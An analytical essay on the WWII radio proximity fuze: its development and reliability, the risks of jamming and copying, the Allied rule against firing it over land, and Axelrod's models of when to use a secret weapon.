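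In August 1940 the US Navy gave the problem top priority among the projects it had passed to civilian scientists, according to the website Early Radio History. Late that year Tuve's team dropped ordinary tubes onto concrete and armour plate and found them tougher than expected. Allen, writing for the Warfare History Network, says the researchers also mounted tubes in metal blocks and fired rifle bullets at them. For more realistic tests they made a gun out of gas pipe, set it up in a farmyard and fired homemade shells straight up. The shells fell back into the field, where the team could open them and see what had broken.

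Tubes made for hearing aids were a good starting point because small parts are strong for their weight. Hinman and Brunetti explain that shrinking every dimension of a part to a tenth reduces its weight a thousandfold but the area supporting it only a hundredfold. The part can then withstand ten times the acceleration.

By the autumn of 1941 only 5 per cent of the tubes were breaking in test firings, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. But every tube in a fuze had to survive, and there were about five of them:

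0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly a quarter of the fuzes would have failed from broken tubes alone. In January 1942, 52 per cent of the fuzes in a test firing worked. The Navy considered that good enough to bring in a manufacturer, the Crosley Corporation.

WW2DB counts 130 electronic parts in a fuze. If each part worked 99.5 per cent of the time, and the failures were independent, the chance of all 130 working would be:

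0.995¹³⁰ ≈ 0.52

To raise the success rate to 80 per cent, the engineers would have had to cut the average part's failure rate from one in 200 to about one in 580. Real failures were not independent, and some parts mattered more than others, but the calculation shows why a fuze made of good parts could still fail half the time.

### Making 22 million of them

Crosley began full production in September 1942 and ran into one problem after another. Many of the faults in the fuze and its later versions appeared only when guns fired it or ships carried it to the tropics:

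- Friction with the air heated the nose of some shells enough to melt a soldered joint.
- The first batteries went flat after several months in hot, damp storage. The replacement kept its acid in a glass capsule that broke when the gun fired.
- Echoes from waves set off shells fired low over the sea.
- A safety device that had passed its tests failed in British shells, because the testers had spun it faster than British guns did.

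Taking a finished fuze apart could show how the Americans had solved some of these problems, but not how they had found the faults or kept a factory from making bad fuzes. According to the official reports, even after the war no written specification or laboratory test could guarantee that a fuze would work in service. The Navy therefore paid for every fuze that met the specification, whether or not it later worked, and relied on inspectors and test firings to maintain quality. New fuzes at that time scored between 70 and 80 per cent.

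The United States made over 22 million fuzes by the end of the war, and Carnegie Science's *developing proximity fuze* reports that 112 companies were involved. Contracts rose from $60 million in 1942 to $450 million in 1945 and totalled about a billion dollars, or about $46 per fuze. The unit cost fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* repeats an estimate that the work used about a quarter of the country's electronics manufacturing capacity and three quarters of its plastics moulding capacity.

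Germany would have needed a great many tubes for any copy of the fuze, because each shot destroys four or five, while a radar set uses the same tubes for months. German industry was already short of tubes for night-fighter radar.

### German work on the same idea

Germany did not need a captured fuze to learn of the idea. Captured German documents show that researchers there worked on proximity fuzes from the early 1930s until the war in Europe ended. They studied or developed at least thirty, and perhaps as many as fifty, designs for use against aircraft, but none went into service. Some used radio, others detected engine noise, and one, from the arms company Rheinmetall-Borsig, sensed electrostatic fields.

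Acoustic fuzes were inherently slow to detect aircraft, because sound takes about 0.06 seconds to cross 20 metres and a shell moving at 300 metres per second travels nearly 18 metres in that time. The most advanced German acoustic fuze, Kranich, was for guided missiles, which did not have to withstand being fired from a gun.

Germany may have failed partly because it pursued so many designs. Tuve's team also began with several types, but in the spring of 1941 it dropped everything except the radio fuze for shells. Another American group kept working on a photoelectric fuze until October 1943, although that fuze was useful only in daylight. Germany had far fewer electronics researchers to spare and spread them over more designs.

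Britain had evidence of the German work on proximity fuzes by November 1939, when an anonymous informant sent British officials in Oslo a packet of German technical secrets known as the Oslo Report. The packet came with a German tube and the design of a prototype fuze meant to sense a target by its effect on an electric field. Butement had already proposed his radio fuze, and the fuzes Britain went on to develop used radio or light. So Britain did not copy the German design, but this is a weak comparison because the Germans had not made that fuze work either.

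Japan did produce a proximity fuze, but for bombs, which put much less stress on their parts than shells do. Invention & Technology says the Japanese made 12,000 of these weapons and used them only once, late in the war. They too were holding back a secret weapon, saving the rest for the expected American invasion, when it would be most useful.

### How long a copy would have taken

A complete American fuze would have told German engineers that a radio could survive being fired from a gun. It would also have shown them the circuit, the tubes and the battery. The time from there to useful numbers can only be estimated, and the best guide is how long the Americans took to get their own designs into production. The dates come from the Naval Historical Center:

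| Fuze | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy 5-inch gun | January 1942: half of test shots succeed | November 1942: first deliveries | 10 months |
| British Navy 4.5-inch gun | Summer 1942: work begins on a narrower version | September 1943: satisfactory production | Over a year |
| US Army 90 mm gun | Spring 1943: smaller design ready | September 1943: production begins | About 5 months |

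The British naval fuze is the most useful comparison, because the main task was to fit an existing design into a narrower shell. The engineers could consult the original designers and use American factories and test ranges, but they still needed an emergency programme in May 1943 to make the fuze work.

A German team would have had none of that help. A captured fuze would have spared it many dead ends, and experience with Germany's own fuzes might have saved some time, but half a year to the start of production still looks optimistic. A year or more seems more likely. A fuze captured in December 1944 could hardly have led to German proximity-fuzed shells before the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered. One captured in mid-1943 might have led to them in the second half of 1944, when large numbers of American bombers were flying over Germany.

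How much harm the first German fuzes did would have depended on how many there were. Crosley was making about 400 a day in the autumn of 1942, or 12,000 a month. Invention & Technology gives 2,400 as the number of time-fuzed shells needed to bring down one aircraft, and the Navy found its proximity fuzes about three times as effective. At those rates, each aircraft would take 800 shells:

12,000 / 800 = 15 aircraft a month

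Bombers flying straight in a large formation would have been easier to hit than aircraft attacking ships, so the real figure might have been several times higher. It would still have been modest for forces that could send out hundreds of bombers in a day. But American output grew quickly after the first few months, and the Germans already had thousands of guns that could have used a better shell. Later in the war, those guns endangered American heavy bombers more than fighters did. US Army Air Forces generals therefore had reason to fear a copy if Germany had a year or more to use it.

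### How easily a jammer could set it off

Jamming was a more immediate danger than copying. A jammer was far easier to build than a fuze, and it made the fuze burst early by sending it a false echo.

The story that Vannevar Bush hid the fuze's vulnerability to jamming so that the military would not reject it rests mainly on the memory of Winfield Salisbury. He worked at Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which developed jammers. In *Proximity Fuse Jamming*, Salisbury recalled that Bush and the physicist Alfred Loomis asked him to find out whether Tuve's fuze could be jammed, while Tuve was telling the armed forces that it could not. He said they wanted to learn of any weakness before the enemy did, and told him to report only to them and keep the work from all military and naval personnel.

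Salisbury took his jammer to North Carolina, where Tuve was firing test shells almost straight up. The shells were supposed to burst shortly before they reached the ground, with a puff of smoke instead of an explosion. They burst at about 30 to 40 feet without the jammer, but the next few, fired with it on, burst at about 4,000 feet. Tuve blamed a bad batch of fuzes, so they fired several more with the jammer off. Those burst at about 30 feet again, which makes a bad batch unlikely. Tuve still refused to accept the result, and Salisbury sent in his own report.

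WW2DB gives the same account but lists Salisbury among its sources, so it does not confirm him independently. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) provides better support by quoting Jack Bowers, an engineer who worked on a later jammer at Wright Field, an Air Forces research centre in Ohio. His laboratory received an urgent order for a jammer after the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. Bowers and his colleagues had never heard of the fuze. When they asked why nobody had developed a jammer earlier, they were told that the fuze's developers had tested it and concluded that nobody could jam it.

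His account fits Salisbury's in showing that the earlier result had not reached the people who needed it, but it does not show that Bush was the reason. Tuve had said he would report the failures as defective samples, and that alone could have left Wright Field with the wrong answer.

Wright Field had a working jammer within two weeks. (WW2DB credits Salisbury with the same speed, perhaps by merging the two episodes.) The task was easier because the shell's body served as the aerial, which restricted the fuze to frequencies between 180 and 220 megahertz. The engineers took a high-powered transmitter that already covered that band and adapted it to sweep across those frequencies repeatedly.

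The Air Forces then tested the jammer at Eglin, an airfield in Florida, by firing live shells towards a B-17 bomber with a crew on board. The gunners aimed slightly to one side, so that any shell the jammer failed to stop would burst at least 240 feet away. They fired about 1,600 shells, one at a time, over roughly three months. Most of the bursts the crew saw were well below them, though some shells came nearly up to their height before the jammer swept through the right frequency. Ingwald Haugen, who operated one of the jammers, said the testers concluded that jamming could significantly reduce the fuze's effectiveness. Shells fired one at a time were easier to jam than shells from a battery firing at full speed would have been.

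The laboratory that Tuve had led eventually agreed. One of its reports, reprinted by the Naval Historical Center, describes the US Army's fuzes as "all relatively vulnerable to enemy countermeasures", although no enemy had yet used any. After the war, engineers kept looking for ways to disguise the signal. In the 1950s, the US Army tested a truck-mounted jammer designed to set off artillery fuzes early.

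Germany could have used a jammer to protect its troops from artillery or its aircraft from anti-aircraft fire. It did not strictly need a captured fuze to build one, because each shell transmitted throughout its flight. Keeping duds out of German hands therefore protected the fuze's design better than its frequency. The operators in the B-17 could pick up the signals of shells coming towards them. German operators with a suitable receiver could have done the same once the Allies were firing the fuze at their troops, if they had known what to listen for.

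The fuze's vulnerability to jamming also partly helped the Allies, because if Germany had copied the fuze, American bombers could have carried jammers to set off the German shells too early. Salisbury's result was therefore directly relevant to the Air Forces' fear of a copy. If Bush did keep it from them, he withheld a reason to worry less about a German copy, as well as a warning about countermeasures.

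### Whether the Germans captured fuzes in the Ardennes

According to several accounts, in December 1944 German troops overran an American ammunition dump containing the new shells, but the accounts differ on what happened next. Price writes that the Germans captured large numbers of the shells. Salisbury puts the number at 20,000 and says the Germans never recognised what they had, because their engineers had told them that no such fuze could survive being fired from a gun. *Shells hunt targets by radio*, a 1945 magazine article, says that an American counterattack recovered the dump intact and that the Germans took no shells.

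The dump could have been captured and then recovered, so Price and the article do not necessarily contradict each other. But the article's claim that no shell was missing is hard to believe, since the dump held thousands and had been in the middle of a battle. Salisbury's figure is also doubtful. He was a jamming specialist in Massachusetts, and he does not explain how he knew the number or how he knew what German engineers had told their army. But his explanation is plausible, because British scientists had also thought a fuze for guns was out of reach during the war.

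German soldiers under fire noticed that something had changed. Allen cites an American intelligence report that German commanders were offering a reward to anyone who found an intact fuze. According to Invention & Technology, the Germans collected shell fragments but could not piece them together before the war ended. Neither account fits Salisbury's claim that the German army had 20,000 complete fuzes and ignored them, though the men who held the dump may not have been the ones looking for a sample.

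By then the Germans could have obtained the fuze from unexploded shells as well as from the dump. The Americans used about 200,000 proximity-fuzed shells in the battle. If even one in twenty had landed without exploding, that would have left 10,000 duds on or under the ground. Some would have broken on impact or fallen behind American lines, but the Germans had a fair chance of finding one in reasonable condition.

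Most likely, the Germans briefly held complete fuzes, may have recovered others, and never worked out how they functioned. The evidence comes mostly from American sources, some of whom may have embellished their accounts. Even if a German laboratory examined a complete fuze, it had less than five months to use what it learned before the war ended.

### The fuze that reached the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union got a working fuze without recovering one from a battlefield. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who spied for the Soviets, stole it in the mid-1940s while working for a defence contractor. According to *12 seconds of silence* (2022), a blog post about a book on the fuze, he handed it to a Soviet agent in an automat (a self-service restaurant).

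The fuze was not for anti-aircraft shells, the most valuable type, so it must have been for bombs, rockets, mortars or field artillery. A bomb or rocket fuze would have shown Soviet engineers the circuit and how the parts fitted together, but not how to make tubes that could survive being fired from a gun.

The manufacturers had tried to guard against theft by dividing up the work. According to WW2DB, the people who assembled the fuzes did not know how to make the parts, and the makers of each part did not know what the others were for. This limited what any one worker could describe to a spy, but neither the division of work nor a rule about where gunners could fire the fuze could stop someone from walking out with a finished one.

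## The rule against firing proximity fuzes where the enemy could recover one

The Combined Chiefs of Staff kept the proximity fuze out of land battles from its first use, in January 1943, until December 1944. Histories describe the order differently. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency, says gunners could fire the fuze "only over water". *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, which developed the fuze, describes a ban on using it where someone might recover a dud on the ground. Allen says the ban covered any place where the enemy could recover a fuze and work out how to copy it.

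The difference matters for guns on friendly soil, where a dud would fall on land but out of the Germans' reach. Gunners in Kent needed special permission to fire the fuze under Baxter's wording, but might not have under Allen's. Baxter's stricter wording was easier to apply, because an officer can usually tell whether his shells will come down in the sea. Under Allen's, an officer firing over land would also have to predict where the front line would be when somebody found the dud.

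### Why the airmen feared their own side's fuze

According to Johns Hopkins APL, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that early use of the proximity fuze would lead to countermeasures, imitation or both. An order of supply from the spring of 1941 put the US Navy first, followed by the British Navy, the US Army and the British Army. The US Navy had pressed hardest for the fuze, and supplying it first suited the Chiefs' caution because most of the Navy's duds would sink.

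The US Army Air Forces objected most strongly. Allen reports that their commander, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, and other senior airmen expected the enemy to obtain the fuze eventually and use it against Allied aircraft. Baxter writes that a German copy might have driven the American Eighth Air Force and the RAF from the sky. The Germans might also have passed the design to Japan.

The airmen's fear made more sense than Fighter Command's fear of chaff. Chaff favoured the side with more bombers, which by 1943 was Britain, but the proximity fuze helped anti-aircraft guns. Over Europe in 1943 and 1944, German gunners had far more aircraft to shoot at than Allied gunners did. If both sides had used the fuze against aircraft there, Germany would probably have gained more.

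The designers tried to reduce the risk by making shells destroy themselves. A switch set off any shell that had passed its target without bursting, partly to protect friendly forces further along the line of fire and partly to leave nothing for the enemy to find. It could not deal with every failure, since a fuze with a dead battery probably had no current to fire the detonator at all. Suppose that 20 per cent of fuzes failed to burst near a target, and that the switch destroyed nine tenths of those shells. Then 100,000 shells would still leave 2,000 duds:

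100,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 2,000

Marines escorted the fuzes by rail, and nobody could leave a transport ship in port until the proper authorities had taken charge of every fuze on board. German engineers might have needed only one good specimen to copy the fuze, so the Chiefs also had to control where the shells fell.

### Warships in the Pacific, then in Europe

The Navy began in the South Pacific because land-based Japanese aircraft were a constant danger to American ships there, and those ships had the 5-inch guns that the first fuzes fitted. In October 1942, the factory was sending 500 fuzes a day to a naval depot in California, where workers fitted them into shells. The Navy flew a tenth of each day's batch back to Virginia for test firing. By mid-November, about 4,500 shells were on their way across the Pacific, and three scientists from the laboratory, newly commissioned as naval officers,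 went out to teach the gunners. The first ships to receive the shells were the carriers Enterprise and Saratoga and the cruiser Helena.

Baxter describes the Helena's success on 5 January 1943 in more detail. Four Japanese dive bombers had attacked an American task force, hitting one cruiser and narrowly missing twice. One of the pilots then flew straight for a while, apparently thinking he was out of range. Two of the Helena's twin gun mounts opened fire, and the aircraft crashed in flames after the second salvo. An aircraft on a steady course is the easiest target for timed shells, so this one kill proved little about how well the fuze worked. It did show that a ship could use the fuze in battle while revealing little to the enemy except unusually accurate fire.

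Ships in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean had to wait about six months longer. Johns Hopkins APL explains that those waters were narrower, and that the Germans were more likely than the Japanese to have radio listening and jamming equipment on shore. With that equipment they might have detected the fuze's radio signal even if every shell sank. The Navy also wanted to learn from the Pacific how reliable the fuze was and how best to use it.

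A team of instructors reached the Mediterranean as the fighting in North Africa was ending and finished its work by the landings in Sicily in July 1943. The rule was difficult to apply in an invasion fleet, because ships close to a beach may have to shoot at aircraft coming from inland, and shells that miss can fall on enemy ground. The self-destruct switch reduced this risk, but gunners off a hostile coast could not be as sure as gunners in the open Pacific that their duds would be lost at sea.

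### The exception for flying bombs

The Chiefs made their most important exception for the defence of England against the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried about a ton of explosive. In the autumn of 1943, Allied intelligence learned that the Germans were preparing to launch V-1s at London and the ports where the invasion force would gather. A member of Merle Tuve's team brought detailed information about the weapon back from London. The Americans built a full-size model, hung it between two towers in New Mexico and fired at it to find which version of the fuze worked best. The Combined Chiefs relaxed the rule, and a shipment of fuzes reached England three months before the first V-1.

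The exception for pilotless bombs risked little, since they carried no crew who could go home and describe what the guns were doing. In the second week of July 1944 the British also moved their guns to the Channel coast, where duds and early bursts would not endanger civilians. Shells fired out to sea sank, and people in England would hand in any that fell on land.

The guns' results improved quickly, as Baxter shows with figures for the share of targets they destroyed in each of the last four weeks of the eighty-day main attack. On the last day of heavy launches, early-warning radar picked up 104 flying bombs. The guns shot down 68, fighters destroyed 14, and barrage balloons brought down 2. Another 16 fell short of the coast, and 4 reached London.

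The fuze was only one of three new American devices on the coast. The SCR-584 radar followed the bomb automatically, and the M-9 predictor worked out where to aim. Baxter thinks it impossible to divide the credit among them, because none would have worked so well without the others. A rough estimate of the fuze's share is still possible. If lethal bursts occur independently, the chance that a bomb survives is:

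chance of survival = e^(−m)

where m is the average number of lethal bursts per bomb. In the last week 21 per cent survived, so m was about 1.56. If the threefold advantage that the US Navy found at sea also held on the coast, timed shells would have produced a third as many lethal bursts:

| Week | Share destroyed | Lethal bursts per bomb (m) | Estimated share with timed shells |
|---|---|---|---|
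| First | 24% | 0.27 | 9% |
| Second | 46% | 0.62 | 19% |
| Third | 67% | 1.11 | 31% |
| Fourth | 79% | 1.56 | 41% |

On this estimate, the fuze roughly doubled the guns' success in the last week. If the fuze was five times as effective as timed shells, the guns would have destroyed about 27 per cent without it.

The number of lethal bursts per bomb rose almost sixfold in a month, but the guns already had the fuze, so the improvement needs another explanation. The crews were probably learning to use the radar and the predictor, and more of the equipment may have been working properly. Better aim would have helped timed shells too, so the rise from 24 to 79 per cent does not measure what the fuze contributed.

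The Chiefs were more cautious about the invasion of France. The British Chiefs of Staff had the question before them by 12 February 1944. The head of the Royal Navy's memorandum of that date, *Use of V.T. Fuzes in "Overlord" and "Anvil"* (The National Archives, 1944), dealt with the landings in Normandy and southern France. The Combined Chiefs eventually let gunners use the fuze to defend the artificial harbours off the Normandy beaches and the port of Cherbourg, but the heavy air attacks they expected there never came. These exceptions were for a few valuable fixed sites where the targets were aircraft, and the Chiefs still refused to let the armies fire the fuze generally over land.

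The main uses of the fuze that Baxter lists in the Pacific land fighting, on Luzon and Okinawa and in bombs dropped on Iwo Jima, came in 1945, after the general release, so they did not break the rule, though that fighting is sometimes cited as a further exception. An earlier breach on a Pacific island would have mattered less than one in Europe. Japan had a smaller electronics industry than Germany, and the Japanese would have had to get a recovered dud or its design to Germany before German gunners could use the fuze against bombers over Europe.

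### What the armies wanted it for

By 1944 the Allied armies had few German aircraft to shoot at, so they wanted the fuze mainly for howitzers firing at troops on the ground. A shell that bursts on impact throws many of its fragments over the heads of men in a trench, but the fuze made the shell burst in the air above them and throw fragments down into the trench.

Gunners could already produce air bursts with time fuzes, but a small timing error made the shell burst far too high or hit the ground before bursting. They usually had to watch the first bursts and correct the setting. The proximity fuze sensed the ground by its radio echo, so shells burst at about the same height over hills and valleys, even in fog or darkness. Baxter reports that in tests against targets in trenches, the fuze made long-range howitzer fire ten times as effective.

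General Ben Lear, who commanded the Army Ground Forces in the United States, called the fuze the most important advance in artillery ammunition since high-explosive shells and pressed for its release. Specialists estimated the shortest time Germany or Japan would need to copy it. On 25 October 1944 the Combined Chiefs agreed to a general release but did not yet set a date.

Baxter gives much of the credit to Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy. King had reason to object, because his ships depended on the fuze to protect them from Japanese aircraft, including kamikazes. A German copy that reached Japan would have endangered his carrier pilots, but he accepted that risk to help soldiers in Europe.

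### The release in December 1944

The planned date for introducing the fuze was 24 or 25 December. Bush went to Europe to discuss the plan at the headquarters of General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander. On 16 December, more than 200,000 German troops attacked a thinly held part of the American front in the Ardennes.

Baxter says the release date was brought forward to 16 December because of the German breakthrough. Since the attack began that morning, the decision must have come that day or soon after. Some gunners may have fired the fuze before Eisenhower gave permission. Allen says a Colonel Axelson's guns did so on 16 December near Monschau, at the northern end of the attack. According to Baxter, anti-aircraft gunners also used the fuze that day, and howitzers first fired it two days later against the German advance towards the Meuse.

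The early release therefore gave the armies the fuze eight or nine days sooner than planned. That would have been valuable in a crisis if the guns had had plenty of shells.

### Whether the fuze won the battle

General George Patton, who commanded the US Third Army, was delighted with the fuze. On 29 December he wrote to the Army's chief of ordnance that his gunners had caught a German battalion trying to cross the river Sauer at night and had killed 702 men "by actual count". NavWeaps quotes him as saying that "the funny fuze won the Battle of the Bulge for us", meaning the Ardennes fighting. Bush later wrote that the fuze had decimated German divisions when Allied aircraft could not fly.

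Hugh Cole, the Army's official historian of the battle, disagreed. In the closing chapter of his book, reproduced in Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, he calls the claims that the fuze halted the German advance "grossly exaggerated". Cole had served on the staff of Patton's army, according to the front matter of *United States Army in World War II*, the series that includes his book.

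Cole bases his case on how few of the shells the field artillery had. About 210,000 rounds with the new fuze were on the Continent in December, most of them for anti-aircraft guns. On the first day, a few field artillery battalions in the US First Army had small stocks. Two battalions in the corps that took much of the initial attack had some, but Cole found no sign that they fired any that day. Gunners used the fuze only a few times before the Allied counterattack in early January.

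His figures also cast doubt on the claim that the Americans used about 200,000 proximity-fuzed shells in the battle. That number is so close to the whole stock that it is probably the number available rather than the number fired. If so, the Germans had far fewer duds to find than 200,000 shells would have left, and a captured ammunition dump would have been a much better source of fuzes.

American guns fired about 1,255,000 artillery rounds in the period Cole covers, which ended on 2 January. Since most of the 210,000 new shells were for anti-aircraft guns, the field artillery had fewer than 105,000 of them. Even if it had fired them all, they would have made up at most:

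105,000 / 1,255,000 ≈ 8 per cent

The true share of shells fired with proximity fuzes was probably nearer 1 per cent, because Cole says the gunners rarely used them. If each of these shells was as effective as ten ordinary ones, they would have added about 9 per cent to the effect of American artillery. Even this estimate is high, because the tenfold gain applied to men sheltering in trenches, and many of the Germans were advancing in the open, where ordinary shells were already deadly.

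The artillery also did some of its most important work before it could make much use of the fuze. It stopped the German attack at Monschau, though Axelson's shells may have contributed. Further south, near Elsenborn, gunners fired 11,500 rounds on the night of 17 December to protect a single infantry battalion. By Baxter's dating, that was the night before howitzers first used the fuze.

Patton's story about the Sauer could still be true. Cole says gunners used the fuze mostly at night or in bad weather, when they could not see well enough to adjust timed shells, and a night river crossing fits that description. Spotter aircraft, which the new shells endangered, were also less likely to be in the way at night. But 702 dead would have been more than a third of a normal German rifle regiment of 1,868 men, an extraordinary result for the guns of one battalion. Patton does not say who counted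 the dead, and he could not compare the result with what ordinary shells would have done to men crowded at a crossing.

Prisoners said that American artillery fire was the worst they had known, and Baxter treats this as evidence for the fuze. Germans had said similar things about ordinary shells. First United States Army's *Report of Operations*, which covers August 1944 to February 1945, quotes a captured officer who said that when American guns concentrated on a position, "not even the birds or rabbits could escape". The report presents the quote as praise for modern artillery in general. Cole adds that no German records of the causes of wounds exist for the period, so nobody can check how many men were hit by shells with the fuze.

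There was better evidence that the fuze worked against flying bombs than against soldiers. Baxter lists the defence of Antwerp, the main Allied supply port, among its successes after the release. The Germans stepped up their V-weapon attacks during the Ardennes offensive, firing an average of at least 235 a week at Antwerp and 121 at Liège. Most of these were V-1s, which the guns could shoot down. American commanders had planned to try the fuze in a belt of anti-aircraft guns protecting Liège, which helps explain why so much of the December stock was anti-aircraft fuzes.

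### What the rule cost soldiers

The proximity fuze might have helped the armies more if they had received it before the fighting in the Ardennes, so the harm done by the rule depends first on when they could have had it. The US Army asked for a million fuzes in September 1942, but Johns Hopkins APL puts production for the Army at only 126,000 by the end of 1943. Factories then had to supply anti-aircraft guns as well as howitzers. The rule therefore deprived soldiers in Italy of very little in 1943, because hardly any fuzes were available for them.

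Production rose sharply in 1944, when factories made 8,301,000 radio proximity fuzes. Baxter says 61 per cent went to the US Army. That is about 5.1 million, or 420,000 a month. From about the spring of 1944, when shells from this larger output could have reached the front, the rule kept a useful weapon from the infantry, first in Italy and then in Normandy.

How much it would have helped can only be guessed. The rate of fire in the Ardennes was equal to about two million American shells a month. Suppose that a quarter of the Army's average monthly output of fuzes, about 105,000, had gone to howitzers in Normandy, and that the guns there fired at the same rate. One shell in twenty would then have had the new fuze. With the tenfold gain from the tests, the artillery's effect on men in trenches would have been:

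0.95 + (0.05 × 10) = 1.45

That is an increase of 45 per cent at best. It would have been smaller in real fighting, because gunners often did not know exactly where the enemy was and many Germans had roofs of earth and timber. The effect on Allied deaths would have been smaller still, since weakening the German infantry does not stop mines or distant guns. About 37,000 Allied soldiers died in the Normandy campaign. If the fuze had prevented 2 to 5 per cent of those deaths, it would have saved roughly 700 to 1,900 lives. In Italy, a smaller campaign, the same percentages would probably mean several hundred lives saved over the rest of 1944.

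The fuze would have been less useful in some of the autumn's fighting. According to First Army's report, eighteen of its field artillery battalions were hauling supplies on 10 September, so better shells would not have helped them. In October gunners fired 169 tons of ammunition into Aachen in one afternoon, at defenders who could shelter in buildings. In the Hürtgen Forest, dense trees kept the artillery from closely supporting the infantry, and the fuze might have burst shells above the treetops because it sensed the nearest large object.

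### What a German fuze could have cost

The lives the rule may have saved were mostly those of bomber crews. At 800 proximity-fuzed shells for each aircraft, compared with 2,400 timed shells, the extra losses from N German fuzes would be:

extra aircraft lost = N/800 − N/2,400 = N/1,200

The subtraction is necessary because German gunners would otherwise have fired ordinary shells, which also brought down aircraft.

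If the Allies had released the fuze to their armies in June 1944 and the Germans had copied it within six months, German gunners could have used it from December until the surrender in May. With 50,000 fuzes a month for five months, they would have brought down about 210 extra aircraft. At about ten men to a heavy bomber, some 2,100 airmen would have been killed or captured. Losses could have been several times higher against large formations. However, German industry would have struggled to supply the rugged tubes for 250,000 fuzes, which would have needed at least a million.

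The Germans could also have fired copies of the fuze from their howitzers, exposing Allied soldiers to the same air bursts. But if both armies had used the fuze on the ground, German troops would probably have suffered more, because the Allies had the advantage in artillery. The Germans began the Ardennes attack with 1,900 guns and rocket launchers, but soon left about half of them behind for lack of transport and ran short of ammunition at the front. The Americans had 4,155 artillery pieces in action by 23 December.

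Whether releasing the fuze in June 1944 would have saved more Allied lives than it lost depends mainly on how long the Germans would have needed to copy it. If they had needed a year, which is more likely than six months, the release would have saved soldiers and caused no bomber losses before the war in Europe ended. If they had needed six months, the airmen lost might have outnumbered the soldiers saved. Commanders in June 1944 did not know how quickly the Germans could copy the fuze or that they would surrender the following May, so keeping the rule through the landings was a reasonable precaution.

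The rule was easier to defend at the start of 1944. On the pessimistic estimate, if the Germans had recovered a fuze in Italy that January, they might have had copies by July, with ten months of heavy Allied bombing still to come. The Allied armies also had too few fuzes that winter to gain much from firing them.

The rule was hardest to defend in the autumn of 1944. Even if the Germans could have copied the fuze in six months, a release in late October would not have given them their own until the spring of 1945. After the Chiefs agreed to the release, secrecy was a weak reason to wait another two months. The Army did need time to move shells to the guns and teach crews to use them, and it had trained 200 officers and men at the laboratories for this purpose. But the ban had made it hard for field gunners to gain experience with the fuze. When the Germans attacked on 16 December, only a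 few of First Army's field artillery battalions had seen it demonstrated, and fewer still had fired it.

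## Calculating when to use a secret weapon

The Chiefs of Staff decided when to release chaff and the proximity fuze through debate and a few rough estimates of losses. Political scientists later treated such choices as a calculation. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that double agents, cracked codes and new weapons pose the same problem. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it may reveal it, and then it will not be available when more is at stake.

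Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game. On average, a player who acts whenever the die shows three or more wins $8.25, one who acts on every roll wins $7, and one who acts only on a six loses $3. These results fit a game in which acting wins the number on the die in dollars and leaves an even chance of being able to act again, while passing costs half the number. A player who waited for sixes would win $12 on average but pay $15 for passing on other rolls.

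### Stakes, stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the idea into a formula for computer attacks. An attacker who has found a flaw in a rival's software can use it now or save it, but the rival may repair the flaw in either case. The formula depends on three quantities:

- Stakes (s) are what the attacker would gain by using the resource now. He knows today's stakes and how often high stakes come up, but not when they will.
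- Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if he uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if he doesn't.

His policy is to act only when the stakes reach some threshold T. Let p be the chance that they do so in a given year, and G the average stakes when they do. A gain next year is worth a little less than the same gain now, so he multiplies it by a discount factor δ, for example 0.9. The value V of owning the resource is then:

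V = p(G + δSV) + (1 − p)δPV

In a year when he acts, he gains G and keeps the resource with probability S. In a year when he waits, he gains nothing and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives:

V = pG / [1 − δP + pδ(P − S)]

The best threshold follows from comparing the two choices on a particular day. Acting is worth s + δSV and waiting is worth δPV, so he should act when:

s ≥ δ(P − S)V

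P − S is how much using the resource raises the risk of losing it, so the right-hand side is the future value he puts at risk by acting.

Suppose a die sets the stakes each year, with δ = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. If he acts on three or more, p is 4/6 and G is 4.5:

V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24) ≈ 5.77

δ(P − S)V = 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 ≈ 2.1

A two is just too low to act on, and a three is enough. Axelrod and Iliev give the value of every policy:

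| Act when the die shows at least | Value of the resource |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 2.94 |

In this example, acting every year gives up only 5 per cent of the best policy's value, while holding out for a six gives up almost half. Waiting is more worthwhile when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy is to wait for a face worth at least 8, and acting every year gives up about a fifth of the value.

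Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon in September 2010, when it stopped exporting rare-earth metals during a dispute with Japan over an arrested trawler captain. Japan released him within three days. But importing countries then paid for production elsewhere, so China could not make the same threat again. China controlled 97 per cent of exports and could probably have kept that power in reserve for years (high persistence), but using it was bound to alarm its customers (low stealth). The captain's release seems a small gain, although nobody can say what better occasion would have come.

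### Adding the harm from a copy

In this model, the worst result of using a resource is that it stops working, so the model accounts for countermeasures but not for the enemy copying the weapon. Axelrod and Iliev came close to addressing copying when they discussed Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They thought its designers might have given too little weight to the harm of breaking a precedent against sabotage by computer. They also suggested extending the model to let both sides attack.

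A single extra term is enough to include imitation. Let H be the total harm the enemy will do with his own version once the secret is out, whether it escaped through use or in some other way. The choice is then between:

acting: s + δSV − (1 − S)H

waiting: δPV − (1 − P)H

Acting is better when:

s ≥ (P − S)(δV + H)

The extra risk of exposure now threatens two things, the future value of the weapon and freedom from enemy copies.

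H matters more when an unused secret is more likely to stay secret. In the dice example, an unused secret has a one-in-five chance of escaping each year. Setting H at 20, more than three times the best possible roll, raises the threshold only from three to four, because the harm will probably come soon anyway. If an unused secret were perfectly safe (P = 1), even a six would do no better than break even with an H of only 10.

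Both sides already knew about chaff, so in that case P must be the chance that the enemy will keep holding it back, not the chance that he doesn't know about it.

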